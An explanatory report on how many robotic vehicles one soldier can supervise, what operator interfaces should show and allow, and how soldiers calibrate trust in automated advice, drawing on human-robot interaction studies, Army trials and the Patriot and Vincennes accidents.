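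Researchers have written the formula in two ways. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2003 paper by Olsen and Goodrich, starts from the share of a user's attention that one robot takes up. In the example, one robot takes 20 seconds out of every 80, or a quarter, so four robots take all of the user's attention. This is the "plus one" version. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 paper on military swarms, writes it as the sum of neglect time and interaction time, divided by interaction time.

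A year later, in *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divided a robot's *activity time* by its interaction time and added nothing to the result. Activity time is how long the robot can act effectively before it needs another command. If the vehicle keeps driving while the soldier corrects its route, its activity time is the full 80 seconds and the answer is still four. If it stands still for the correction, its activity time is only 60 seconds and the answer is three, which is the number of vehicles moving at any moment. A planner who uses someone else's fan-out figure needs to know whether the activity time included interaction time.

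Even a short delay can reduce the number of vehicles one soldier can command. If the radio link is poor and the soldier has to wait 10 seconds for a fresh picture before each instruction, every interaction takes 30 seconds instead of 20. With vehicles that can run unattended for 60 seconds, the soldier can then command three (60 ÷ 30 + 1) instead of four. Better driving software could make up for the delay, but the vehicles would have to run unattended for 90 seconds to bring the number back to four.

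One soldier can command at most four robots, because commanding four leaves no time to drink water, answer the platoon commander or look out of the window.

### What the estimate gives for real machines

Measured figures vary with the job. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator could command 8 to 12 robots. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used Olsen and Wood's formula to choose its fleet sizes. In pilot studies, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a lost satellite signal took about 38 seconds, including five seconds for the pilot to work out what was going on. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. The researchers also allowed for other jobs, such as relaunching a drone after charging, and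 tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

Military pilots have so far tried smaller numbers. In a training event at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries while flying their own aircraft, according to Hodges in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. Valkyries are uncrewed jets that fly partly by themselves.

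On the Lava regiment's supply run, the software drove 18.6 kilometres and a soldier drove 1.4. If distance is a rough guide to time, this gives a fan-out of about 14 vehicles per dispatcher, which is almost certainly too high. The software's 93% share of the distance measures only steering, and time an operator spends watching a vehicle steer itself doesn't count as neglect. The soldier probably also took over on the hardest stretches, where vehicles go slowly and each kilometre takes longer. If several vehicles followed the same route close together, they would all reach those stretches, and need a driver, at about the same time.

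### When several robots need help at once

The fan-out estimate works best when robots need help at different times. Crandall and Cummings (2007) studied teams of identical robots doing independent tasks far from their operator. This sensible simplification suits a warehouse better than a battlefield, where one jammer can stop every vehicle on the road at once.

Suppose a jammer stops all four vehicles in the example at the same moment. The soldier starts on A immediately, but B waits 20 seconds, C waits 40 and D waits 60, even though the soldier works as fast as before and nobody has made a mistake. The average demand on the soldier's attention doesn't reflect these delays. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) makes the same distinction between average demand and the bottlenecks that form when several robots need attention together.

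*Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn to handle objects, measured how often one robot needed human help in four tasks and calculated the load for ten robots sharing an operator. Ten robots handling test tubes would keep the operator busy 30.8% of the time, and ten handling disks 8.5%. The researchers didn't run ten robots together, and they warn that these averages don't limit how many alerts could arrive at once or how long the waits could be.

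If the ten test-tube robots failed independently, two or more would need help at once only about 4% of the time, but failures under shellfire wouldn't be independent. The paper suggests putting alerts in a queue and pausing only the robot that is waiting. A paused robot in a laboratory loses a minute of work, but on a supply route in Ukraine, an FPV drone may well find it before the operator responds to its alert.

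Enemy fire also changes neglect time and interaction time. Craters and smoke shorten the time a vehicle can manage alone, and a frightened soldier with a bad picture takes longer to sort out each problem. If neglect time drops from 60 seconds to 20 while interaction time doubles to 40, the estimate falls from four vehicles to one and a half. A unit that gave each soldier four vehicles based on calm conditions would then have more than twice as many as its soldiers could handle.

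A commander could plan for this by giving each soldier fewer vehicles than the estimate allows, or by keeping a spare operator who takes over half the vehicles when trouble starts. Both options require more soldiers, and the robots were supposed to reduce that number. Deciding beforehand what a vehicle does while it waits for its operator also helps, since one that backs into cover can wait much longer than one that stops in the open.

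### One order for a whole group

A soldier can direct far more robots by giving orders to groups than by commanding each robot separately, which takes work in proportion to the number of robots. If one 20-second order sends off five vehicles that can run for 60 seconds before needing another, a group takes no more attention than a single vehicle, and the soldier can manage four groups, or 20 vehicles. Such an order might be to search a defined area for the enemy, an example from The Cipher Brief's *autonomy on the battlefield*.

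DARPA tested this on a large scale in OFFSET, an earlier programme on swarms for fighting in towns, which held six field exercises at American military training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes one team's system, which included about 200 real ground and air vehicles and 250 simulated ones. One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and deployed the whole swarm from near the mock battle. The commander used mission plans prepared in advance and added new tactics during the mission. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

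OFFSET is the best evidence that one person can set a hundred robots to work. It is weaker evidence that one person can look after them all, because a swarm can finish its mission after losing ten robots. A platoon waiting for ammunition needs the particular vehicle carrying it. If that vehicle gets stuck in a ditch, the soldier has to attend to it individually, and group orders no longer reduce the soldier's workload until it is moving again.

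*From One to Many* (2024), an experiment on people interacting with robot swarms, found that the task became more difficult for participants as the number of active robots rose, particularly in longer sessions. Participants also became more emotionally aroused. The researchers concluded that a system could adjust both difficulty and arousal by deactivating some of the robots.

### The Army's 2026 simulation

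On 30 September 2026 the US Army Research Laboratory published a study in which 13 soldiers operated a mixed air and ground formation in a two-week simulation. They had a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft from the Army's planned Future Vertical Lift family, and shared "launched effects" (small drones and munitions released by other vehicles or aircraft). People controlled the opposing force. According to Military Times, the soldiers adapted quickly and found effective ways to coordinate, and their reported workload stayed stable as the missions grew more complex.

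This is encouraging, particularly because a human enemy, unlike a scripted one, can look for weaknesses. Two weeks is also long enough for a crew to get past the first clumsy days. But the study provides little evidence about how many robots one soldier can command. If all 13 soldiers worked at once, there were more than three for each of the four main vehicles and aircraft. The result is better evidence that a fairly well-staffed crew can cope with mixed equipment.

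The finding of "stable" workload is also weaker than it sounds because so few people took part. If researchers measure 13 soldiers in an easy mission and again in a hard one, a standard statistical test will usually detect only a large increase in workload, of roughly 0.85 standard deviations or more, and could easily miss a moderate one. If the 13 formed a single crew, the researchers observed only one team, which may have had an unusually good leader. Another team might have coordinated badly with the same machines.

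The soldiers also rated their own workload. People can keep their workload steady by dropping tasks, for example by checking one vehicle less often, so researchers need to look at what the soldiers missed as well as how busy they felt.

A simulation also leaves out cold, deafening noise and the fear of dying. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, published in September 2026, compared people doing a task with robots in a virtual setting and in a real one, where they had to move quickly between rooms. By the final trial, the real-world participants reported a higher workload, at 0.70 against 0.58. This difference was barely statistically significant, and there was no significant difference across all the trials combined. Trust was about the same in both settings. This is modest evidence that a simulation understates workload, and neither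 setting included enemy fire.

A simulation with 13 soldiers also can't show how often rare disasters happen. If one mission in a hundred ends with every vehicle needing help at once, a two-week trial could easily miss it. The Army would learn more by repeating the exercise outdoors with several crews, raising the number of robots per soldier until performance broke down, and jamming the radios without warning.

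### Who drives, who watches and who guards the operator

The crews of today's ground robots are much larger than the fan-out estimates suggest. The Ukrainian supply run with Akim needed one soldier to steer and another to watch the road. In the US Army's experimental platoon, the ground section had nine soldiers for three armed vehicles and two four-legged robots. Young and Winstead write that the soldiers who ran the four-legged robots also flew the section's two small drones, but only when the robots weren't in use.

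In a July exercise of the US Army's RCV Pilot-24 trials, a platoon from a cavalry troop directed four robotic combat vehicles from two crewed ones. The soldiers concluded that they needed a third crewed vehicle to operate effectively and to talk on several radio networks, according to DVIDS, the American military's news service. By September their unit had reorganised to use three control vehicles for four robots. Some of the extra work was talking to one another and reporting to the company commander, which fan-out does not measure.

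Better driving software mostly helps the driver. Somebody still has to watch for the enemy, so a unit that buys self-driving vehicles may be able to cut drivers but still need every lookout. A remaining driver could do some of the watching, but then couldn't also take on three more vehicles.

The operator also needs protection, because a soldier looking at a screen isn't watching for threats. Some operators in the experimental platoon worked close to the fighting. Those who ran the four-legged robots sometimes entered buildings with the lead rifle squad to report what was behind a wall or up the stairs. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a US Army Research Laboratory study of an earlier form of this problem, examined whether tank gunners could keep watch around their own vehicle while operating a robot, and whether automatic target cues would help. For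 operators on foot, the simplest answer is to have another soldier stand guard, and that soldier should be counted as part of the crew.

Shifts increase the number of soldiers needed again. Keeping one soldier at a post around the clock takes three soldiers working eight hours each. If one supervisor can manage four supply vehicles, with one lookout and one guard, then operating the four vehicles around the clock takes nine soldiers, plus the technicians who repair them.

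Using nine soldiers is still worthwhile for hauling supplies, because four UGVs carrying 200 kilograms each move as much in one trip as 40 infantrymen carrying 20 kilograms each. Armed robots like those of the experimental platoon save few soldiers, if any.

The Defense News opinion article *How to navigate the cycle of autonomy hype* (2023) warns that armies confuse easing the strain on a crew, shrinking the crew of one vehicle, and reducing the number of people in a whole formation. It argues that some uncrewed formations may need more people, vehicles, fuel and radio traffic than crewed ones. Many of those people would work further back, where they are more likely to survive. But their radio signals can give away their position, and a missile strike on a room of dispatchers could leave every vehicle on the route without an operator.

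## What must the interface tell the soldier, and what must it let the soldier do?

A soldier who supervises several robotic vehicles spends much of each interaction working out what one of them is doing. With human subordinates this takes almost no time. A private who doesn't understand an order looks puzzled or sets off slowly, a tired one stumbles over his report, and a frightened one keeps watching the same hedge. The sergeant notices without asking. A robot gives no such signs when a sensor is failing or its map is wrong. The *interface* is everything a soldier uses to follow and direct a machine, including the screen, sounds and controls. It has to replace the signals that people give off by accident, so designers must decide beforehand which of those signals matter.

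A robot's movement can replace some of them. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a simulation in which a robot guessed what each of 20 people wanted to reach and helped them get there. With ordinary motion, people could tell halfway through a trial that the robot had understood them only 38 times in 100. This rose to 96 when the software changed the motion to make the goal more obvious, and to 99 with a stronger version of the change. Some participants found the strongest version too assertive and preferred the middle setting.

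People also seem to want this feedback. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), 25 people used a joystick-controlled robot for a shelving task and a sorting task. In each task, only three preferred an interface that gave no feedback about the robot's estimate of their intention. On a battlefield, though, an enemy could also read a vehicle's exaggerated movements, and a dispatcher ten kilometres away can't see them, so most of the information has to reach the soldier through a screen or a headset.

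### Three levels of transparency

The US Army Research Laboratory has a widely used scheme for deciding what an interface should show. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) call an interface transparent if it helps the operator understand a machine's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. They adapted the scheme from the engineer Mica Endsley's account of *situation awareness*, in which a person notices things, understands what they mean in combination, and predicts what will happen next.

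Suppose a scouting robot sends this message: "Moving to north side of barn to watch crossroads. South side has better view, but possible mines on track. Arrival in four minutes, 70% chance of clear view."

The first sentence is level 1, which covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. The soldier learns from it where the robot is going. Given only this sentence, the soldier might see the robot drive past the better position and conclude that it had broken down.

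Level 2 is the reasoning, including the constraints the software took into account, in this case the possible mines. A soldier who knows that engineers cleared the track that morning can correct the robot, which would be impossible if the screen showed only a destination.

At level 3, the interface shows the software's prediction and how uncertain that prediction is. The soldier can then decide whether four minutes is soon enough, and whether a 30% chance of a blocked view justifies sending a drone as well.

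In Endsley's account each stage builds on the one before, but Chen and colleagues don't think an interface always needs all three levels. A soldier in a hurry may manage with the proposed action and the expected result. Chen and colleagues also don't expect transparency to increase trust in every case. If the extra information shows that the machine is unreliable, the soldier should trust it less.

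More information also takes longer to read. Chen and colleagues suggest having software do the arithmetic and using pictures that people grasp quickly, such as vehicle icons sized to show how soon each vehicle will arrive. A soldier who already knows the machine may need very little information. According to *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025), people doing a highly familiar task can infer what a machine will do from its visible actions alone.

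### What the experiments found

Early tests were encouraging. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) applied the model to two interfaces, one for infantry working with a ground robot, and found that teams performed better as transparency increased. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, software recommended two plans for each mission to a person directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. More transparency improved performance without raising workload or slowing responses.

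In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested software's explanations with and without its advice. They had 142 students at the University of Western Australia choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The students had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and adjust for conditions such as traffic. The software recommended a vehicle in half the missions and was right 82.5% of the time. One group saw no extra information, a second saw the software's final scores as bar charts, and a third also saw how it had calculated them.

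| Extra information | Average time for a correct decision | Workload, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Final scores (roughly level 2) | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| Scores and their calculation (roughly level 3) | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

People who saw the most information were faster than those who saw only the scores, and they reported less effort. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple symbols. The likely reason is that someone who sees only a final score has to redo the sum to check it, whereas a missing traffic symbol is obvious at a glance. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also attributes its faster decisions to icons, and notes that slower results elsewhere typically came from text explanations. The scout's message would probably work better as a route on a map with a mine symbol beside it.

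Recommendations raised students' overall accuracy from 85% to 89%. Extra information helped students choose correctly only when it came with a recommendation, and their accuracy then averaged 91%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the test of whether recommendations changed the effect of the information was not statistically significant. Students were slightly better at spotting faulty information without a recommendation (94% against 93%).

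Another design lets the soldier ask for an explanation when he wants one. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, first on 73 students and then on another 88, using software whose advice was right 80% of the time. The students asked for the fuller display on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, mostly when a mission looked difficult. Being able to choose made them no more accurate than having either the fuller or the simpler display all the time. Relying on how difficult a mission looks is also risky for a soldier, since a mission can look easy because the map is wrong.

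Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these two experiments with four earlier ones. Across all six, people using the fuller display made faster and more accurate decisions with less workload, but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. In the first of the two new experiments, students accepted 88% of good advice with the sparse display and 92% with the full one. If 80 of 100 recommendations are right, that is about three more correct decisions. The full display doesn't help with the 20 wrong recommendations, which are the ones likely to get a vehicle destroyed. A meta-analysis of 89 experiments, which *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* summarises, found improvements in speed and error rates and a possible increase in over-reliance.

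Showing uncertainty has helped less than one might expect. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* tested software that described itself as "somewhat" or "highly" confident, and found that this didn't help people use it more accurately. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding uncertainty didn't increase operators' trust any further, which may be a good thing. The scout's "70%" might be more useful if the screen shaded the part of the crossroads that the robot probably won't see.

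The Australian participants were students who sat at a desk and made one decision at a time, with at most a minute for each. They were still improving when the experiments ended. A trained soldier might use the displays better, or might ignore them under fire.

None of these studies establishes how often a robot should report. Major General Cain Baker, who commands the US Army's aviation centre, complained that pilots already have several iPads and data feeds in the cockpit. According to Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors*, he recalled that the crew of a scout helicopter he had worked with "was not calling me every two seconds". The crew knew what he needed and otherwise got on with the job. A scouting robot could roughly imitate that crew by updating its icon continuously but sounding an alert only when its arrival time, its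 route or the enemy's position changes enough to affect the plan.

### Ways of giving an order

The oldest method is a hand controller. The US Navy put Xbox 360 controllers on Virginia-class submarines to move the camera masts that replaced periscopes, after sailors complained about an expensive and unintuitive joystick, according to SlashGear's *5 Weapons & Vehicles The US Military Operates With XBOX Controllers*. Many recruits already know how to use an Xbox controller. When one controller drives several vehicles, a soldier can easily steer the wrong one, such as by sending vehicle A out from behind a wall when he thinks he has selected vehicle B. The screen should mark the selected vehicle clearly, and the vehicle could flash a small light when nobody hostile is likely to see it.

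A map lets the soldier give the robot a destination and leave the steering to software, but touching the screen may not mark the destination precisely enough. If ten centimetres of screen show two kilometres of ground, a fingertip one centimetre wide covers 200 metres, which could include both banks of a river. The map may also be out of date. An interface can reduce both problems by zooming in before it accepts the point and by showing when a drone or another robot last surveyed the area.

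Gestures are silent and let the soldier keep watching the ground ahead. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a handheld controller and a body-worn one that might use gestures or a joystick, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon Seeks Wearable & Handheld Tech for Soldiers*. But a corporal who points out a trench to a comrade doesn't want the robot to drive into it, so a gesture system needs some deliberate signal that an order is starting.

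Speech is getting a lot of attention as a way to control machines. Mediafax's *Cum se transformă armata americana*, a Romanian report that relays Axios, describes how crews of future American tanks and the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle would use simple English commands to operate sensors, radios and drones. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* reports that laboratory robots already use generative AI to understand and answer ordinary language. Noise can cause errors, for example when a radio cuts off the first word of "don't enter the barn" and the robot receives the opposite order. Ambiguity is harder to remove, because the meaning of "the house on the left" depends on which way the speaker is facing.

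Engineers can also restrict the language. Hepworth and colleagues describe JSwarm, a command language for guiding swarms that borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language. Its expressions map directly onto things a machine can compute, so they are short and leave little room for interpretation. But a soldier may need to say something that a restricted language can't express. If the language has a command for "return" but none for "return unless the medic still needs you", he will probably choose "return" and leave out the condition. An ordinary-language system would accept the whole sentence, but might misunderstand it without anybody noticing.

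Speech and touch work better together. A soldier could say "watch that crossroads" while touching it on the map, and software could reject the order if the words and the touch didn't match.

### The read-back

In a *read-back*, whoever receives an order repeats it before acting, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic controllers. When a robot repeats an order, it shows only that it picked up the words correctly. If there are two bridges in the area, a robot that answers "go to the bridge" hasn't told the soldier which one it will go to.

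A good read-back shows how the software has interpreted the order. Say a sergeant tells the scout to watch the crossroads from the barn and stay off the road. The screen marks a barn, draws a route, and displays: "Route crosses road once, at culvert. If link fails, return to this position." The sergeant can now check whether it is the right barn. He can also see that the software interpreted "stay off the road" as "don't drive along it", and he can forbid the crossing if he meant something stricter. The vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' evacuation story gives this kind of read-back.

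Reading back each order for approval takes time. If a soldier can manage four vehicles with 20-second interactions, adding a five-second read-back to each interaction reduces that to 3.4. Soldiers who have to approve every trivial order will also start pressing "confirm" without reading. It makes sense to require approval when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as sending a vehicle into a minefield or releasing a weapon. For a small change of speed, the robot can act while the screen displays the new setting. A stop command should never wait for confirmation.

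### A lost link

A screen that still looks normal after the radio link fails is dangerous, because a frozen picture from a moving vehicle looks much like a live picture from a parked one. The interface should show the age of the last picture and how far the vehicle may have gone since. At six kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers 100 metres a minute, so after three minutes the map should show a circle with a 300-metre radius around its last known position.

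The screen can also show where and when each link failed, which helps the soldier judge the cause. If one vehicle loses contact as it enters a valley, a hill is probably blocking the signal. He should suspect jamming if all four lose contact at once, and sending a fifth down the same road would then be a mistake.

Before a vehicle leaves, the soldier has to choose what it will do if it loses contact. A scout, for example, might stay hidden and keep recording. The screen must keep showing this choice after the vehicle loses contact, so the soldier knows where to look for it.

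Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who directed the US Army's office for rapid capabilities, worried in Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027* that a robot might wander off the battlefield or that an adversary might take one over. A boundary on the map can deal with the wandering. Unlike jamming, a takeover leaves the vehicle receiving orders, but from the wrong person. The vehicle therefore has to check that each command comes from an authorised controller, and the soldier needs a way to revoke the access of any controller the enemy captures.

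### The stop command

A soldier who tells an armed robot to stop may want it to stop moving, stop firing, or both. Stopping a vehicle on a railway crossing might be the worst option. The robot therefore needs separate controls for movement and for the weapon, and both must stay in the same place whatever is on the screen. The display should also distinguish "stop sent" from "vehicle stopped", since a soldier who sees only the first might walk in front of a moving vehicle.

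A radio command can't stop a vehicle that has no radio link. The controller could instead send a regular signal, with the vehicle set to halt if it receives no signal for, say, five seconds. Train drivers have a similar device, a pedal or handle they must keep pressing. But this rule gives the enemy an easy way to stop every vehicle on the road, by jamming the signal. An army could apply the rule only to the weapon, so that after five seconds without a signal the gun locks and the vehicle drives into cover. Jamming would still disable the gun, which some commanders won't accept.

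Soldiers beside the vehicle also need to be able to stop it without first finding its operator. A large red button would work, although an enemy soldier could press it too. On a supply vehicle that seems an acceptable risk, since an enemy close enough to press the button could usually disable the vehicle anyway.

### Handing control back

A person who has not been watching is poorly prepared to take over. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* describes how operators of remotely supervised ships who have lost track of events miss problems because the automation raised no alert, or follow automated instructions that are wrong. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on people working with AI, finds that results depend partly on how smoothly responsibility passes between the person and the AI, and on whether the person can still keep track of the situation.

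Handovers vary in urgency. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) describes the design of an experiment in which one person watches two UGVs while flagging yellow vehicles and counting objects in photographs. At some obstacles the UGV needs no help. At others the person may take over to go faster, and at the most hazardous ones they must take over. An interface should make clear which case applies, because someone who answers an optional request first may leave the other UGV stuck.

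The three levels are a reasonable guide to what a request for help should contain. An operator who receives only "Help needed" has to work out the whole situation himself. "Stopped at fallen tree. Gap on left 20 centimetres too narrow. Drone overhead, cover 30 metres behind" gives him what happened, why the vehicle can't continue, and roughly what to do first. A short replay of the last ten seconds of video would also help.

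Slow vehicles give the operator more time to respond. At six kilometres an hour, software that detects an obstacle 25 metres ahead can give him 15 seconds' warning. If he doesn't respond, the vehicle can usually halt or back away. The software should keep driving until he actively accepts control, for instance by holding down a switch. Otherwise, there may be a few seconds when neither is driving.

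Some engineers would like the machine to judge whether the operator is ready, from signs such as heart rate or eye movements. This would give the robot some of the information a sergeant gets from a private's face. Vogl (2026), of the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, cautions in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* that detecting a change in someone's condition doesn't establish what it means or whether the automation should intervene. A racing heart may mean that the operator can't cope, or that he has just run upstairs. For now the held switch is simpler, and it at least shows that the operator is present.

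### The search for one controller

A soldier who learns all this on one robot may have to start again on the next. "Today, everything has its own controller," Rasch told Breaking Defense. Separate controllers add to training time, and somebody has to carry them and keep them charged. They also make mistakes under stress more likely. If the same button applies the brake on one controller and releases it on another, a soldier who has just switched vehicles may well press it out of habit.

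The US Army has long been trying to fix this. Ann Roosevelt of Defense Daily reported on a common controller for Future Combat Systems, a large modernisation programme that the Army later cancelled. Work on the controller continued, and by 2010 Lockheed Martin had redesigned it after comments from users. It was meant to operate both a small ground robot and a small drone, according to Shephard Media's *AUSA 10*. An Army official later said in an article reposted by SD Québec that the service was "very close" and hoped to decide on a common controller by late in the 2019 fiscal year. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit was asking companies for prototypes again. Slides in the U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (2026) still list common control as an aim.

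Designing the interface is difficult partly because soldiers need different devices. An infantryman wants something he can carry on his chest, while a crew inside an armoured vehicle has room for several screens. The plan Rasch described for the 2024 to 2027 fiscal years includes a phone-like device for soldiers on foot and a built-in controller for armoured crews. Soldiers asked for "simple things", and an official quoted by DefenseScoop thought the shape of the device mattered less than common software, which would let a soldier move from one machine to another without learning a new system.

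Companies now sell such software. In October 2026 Forterra introduced OASIS-OneLink, which it says can control machines from different manufacturers through one interface, according to Military Times' *One user interface, multiple autonomous systems* (2026). The company also says an Army training centre has begun using it. A shared interface could make trials of new robots fairer, because unfamiliar controls would be less likely to cause a poor result. Independent figures on errors or training time would be better evidence than the seller's claims.

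The Pentagon began its own project, the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, in January 2026. It is meant to let one operator command a mixed fleet, according to a Pentagon statement quoted in *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Results will come only after the programme ends.

A fault in a common interface, or an enemy who breaks into it, could affect every robot in the unit. A common interface may also make different machines look alike. If a bomb-disposal robot and an armed one share an icon, a menu and a "go" button, a tired soldier could send the wrong one. The shared controls should cover moving, stopping and returning, while weapons should have a separate switch and a distinctive colour.

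The Army planned to test some of this with soldiers between October and December 2026, when two platoons' worth of robots would go to the National Training Center with new autonomy software and work on their shared "Warfighter Machine Interface" (Breaking Defense, 2025). Commanders there could usefully count how often a soldier sends a correct order to the wrong vehicle.

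## Do soldiers trust robots too much or too little, and would they follow one?

A good interface can show a soldier what a robot is about to do, but the soldier still has to decide whether to rely on the robot. Armies have trusted machines both too little and too much. In the British exercise with a new digital map, the staff went back to paper after the map showed some units in out-of-date positions. In 2003, reliance on automation contributed to American Patriot missile batteries shooting down friendly aircraft. As planning software improves, soldiers may also have to decide whether to go where a machine sends them.

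### Performance trust and moral trust

Trusting a robot can mean several things. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman studied the words ordinary people use about trust and sorted them into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. Wood explains that they combine the first two into *performance trust* and the last two into *moral trust*. A machine is capable if it can do a task at all, and reliable if it can do it repeatedly and in varied conditions. People mostly want performance from machines, but they usually want to trust other people in both ways.

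Performance trust and moral trust can conflict. Wood describes a targeting system that finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them without fail, but never takes account of nearby civilians. It deserves performance trust but no moral trust. A system that holds back when civilians are close would complete fewer strikes, so it would look less reliable to anyone who counted only completed strikes. Trust also depends on the mission. Soldiers in a conventional war might trust a very lethal drone that peacekeepers would consider useless or harmful.

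A machine without feelings can earn performance trust by building up a good record, but moral trust is harder. A UGV that reports a clear track may be wrong, but it is neither sincere nor insincere, because it has no beliefs to hide. It may reliably hold its fire near civilians, but its designers deserve the credit for that restraint. Wood similarly writes that safeguards can show that a system's deployers sincerely respect the laws of war.

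Moral trust in a robot is mostly trust in the people behind it. A medic who loads a wounded man onto a UGV needs it to reach the hospital, not to care about him. She also needs the manufacturer and her own army to have been honest about how often it breaks down.

### What each mistake costs

*Calibrated trust* means relying on a machine as much as its abilities warrant. The right amount of reliance changes with conditions because the machine's performance does. Suppose a UGV's software has to pick the better of two tracks. It is right nine times in ten on dry ground, but only six times in ten after heavy rain, because its map was made before the rain turned the ground to mud. An experienced driver is right eight times in ten in any weather.

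Over 50 dry trips and 50 wet ones, a unit that always follows the software chooses correctly 75 times, and one that always follows the driver does so 80 times. A unit that follows the software in dry weather and the driver in wet weather chooses correctly 85 times. In this example, trusting the software too much leads to ten fewer correct choices, and trusting it too little leads to five fewer.

The count leaves out how serious each mistake is. A driver who double-checks a good route loses a few minutes, but one who accepts a bad route may lose the vehicle. In air defence both mistakes can kill people, because a crew that ignores a correct warning may be hit by a missile and a crew that believes a false one may shoot down a friendly aircraft.

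Researchers call excessive reliance on a machine *automation bias* and unjustified rejection of its advice *algorithm aversion*. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two forms of automation bias. In an *error of commission*, someone acts on wrong advice, as when a dispatcher sends a vehicle down a mined road that the screen shows as clear. In an *error of omission*, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a dispatcher overlooks a stuck vehicle that sent no alert.

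### The Patriot and the Vincennes

A Patriot battery has to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. Two Patriot accidents in 2003, including the loss of the British Tornado, killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe an initial error by an automated aid, followed by a combination of human and machine failures. They partly blame the automated tracking and the practice of defaulting to the automated settings, in addition to the faulty identification equipment.

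That practice is understandable, because a crew that stops to check a correct warning may not survive. But it means that the excessive trust came partly from the organisation. According to Kahn and colleagues, if standing procedures require operators to trust a machine more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with senior officers and isn't really automation bias in the operator.

Kahn and colleagues illustrate the opposite mistake with an earlier accident. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly classed the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. That stress makes it hard to say how much the crew distrusted the system and how much they were confused. Still, a rule that always gives humans the final say would not have saved the airliner.

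Three accidents can't show whether crews more often trust machines too much or too little, because nobody investigates the many occasions when a crew trusted a machine and was right. To find out, researchers need to give people both good and bad advice and count how often they follow each.

### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by looking at its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to decide.

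After most answers, the participant received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change the answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. They randomized whether the advice was right.

The people who knew least about AI changed their answers after its advice in about 20% of rounds, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which people rely on AI too much when they know a little about it and become careful again as they learn more.

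The pattern is plausible, but the measure is a poor test of it because a changed answer counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong. The drop from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people spotted the bad advice, or that they ignored all advice. Also, only 25 participants were at the top of the scale, having answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

The participants were also barely better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart isn't foolish to take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. A soldier who identifies aircraft for a living has much better reasons to disagree with it.

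When the adviser was well tested, people changed their answers most often for a human, but when it was still in testing, they did so more often for the AI. If soldiers behave the same way, they may trust prototypes too much.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They compared the groups' responses to AI advice using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

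| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Didn't follow right AI advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

The percentages for following wrong advice look low because they are out of all trials, including those where the advice was right. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. Cadets also behaved roughly as people with calibrated trust should. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

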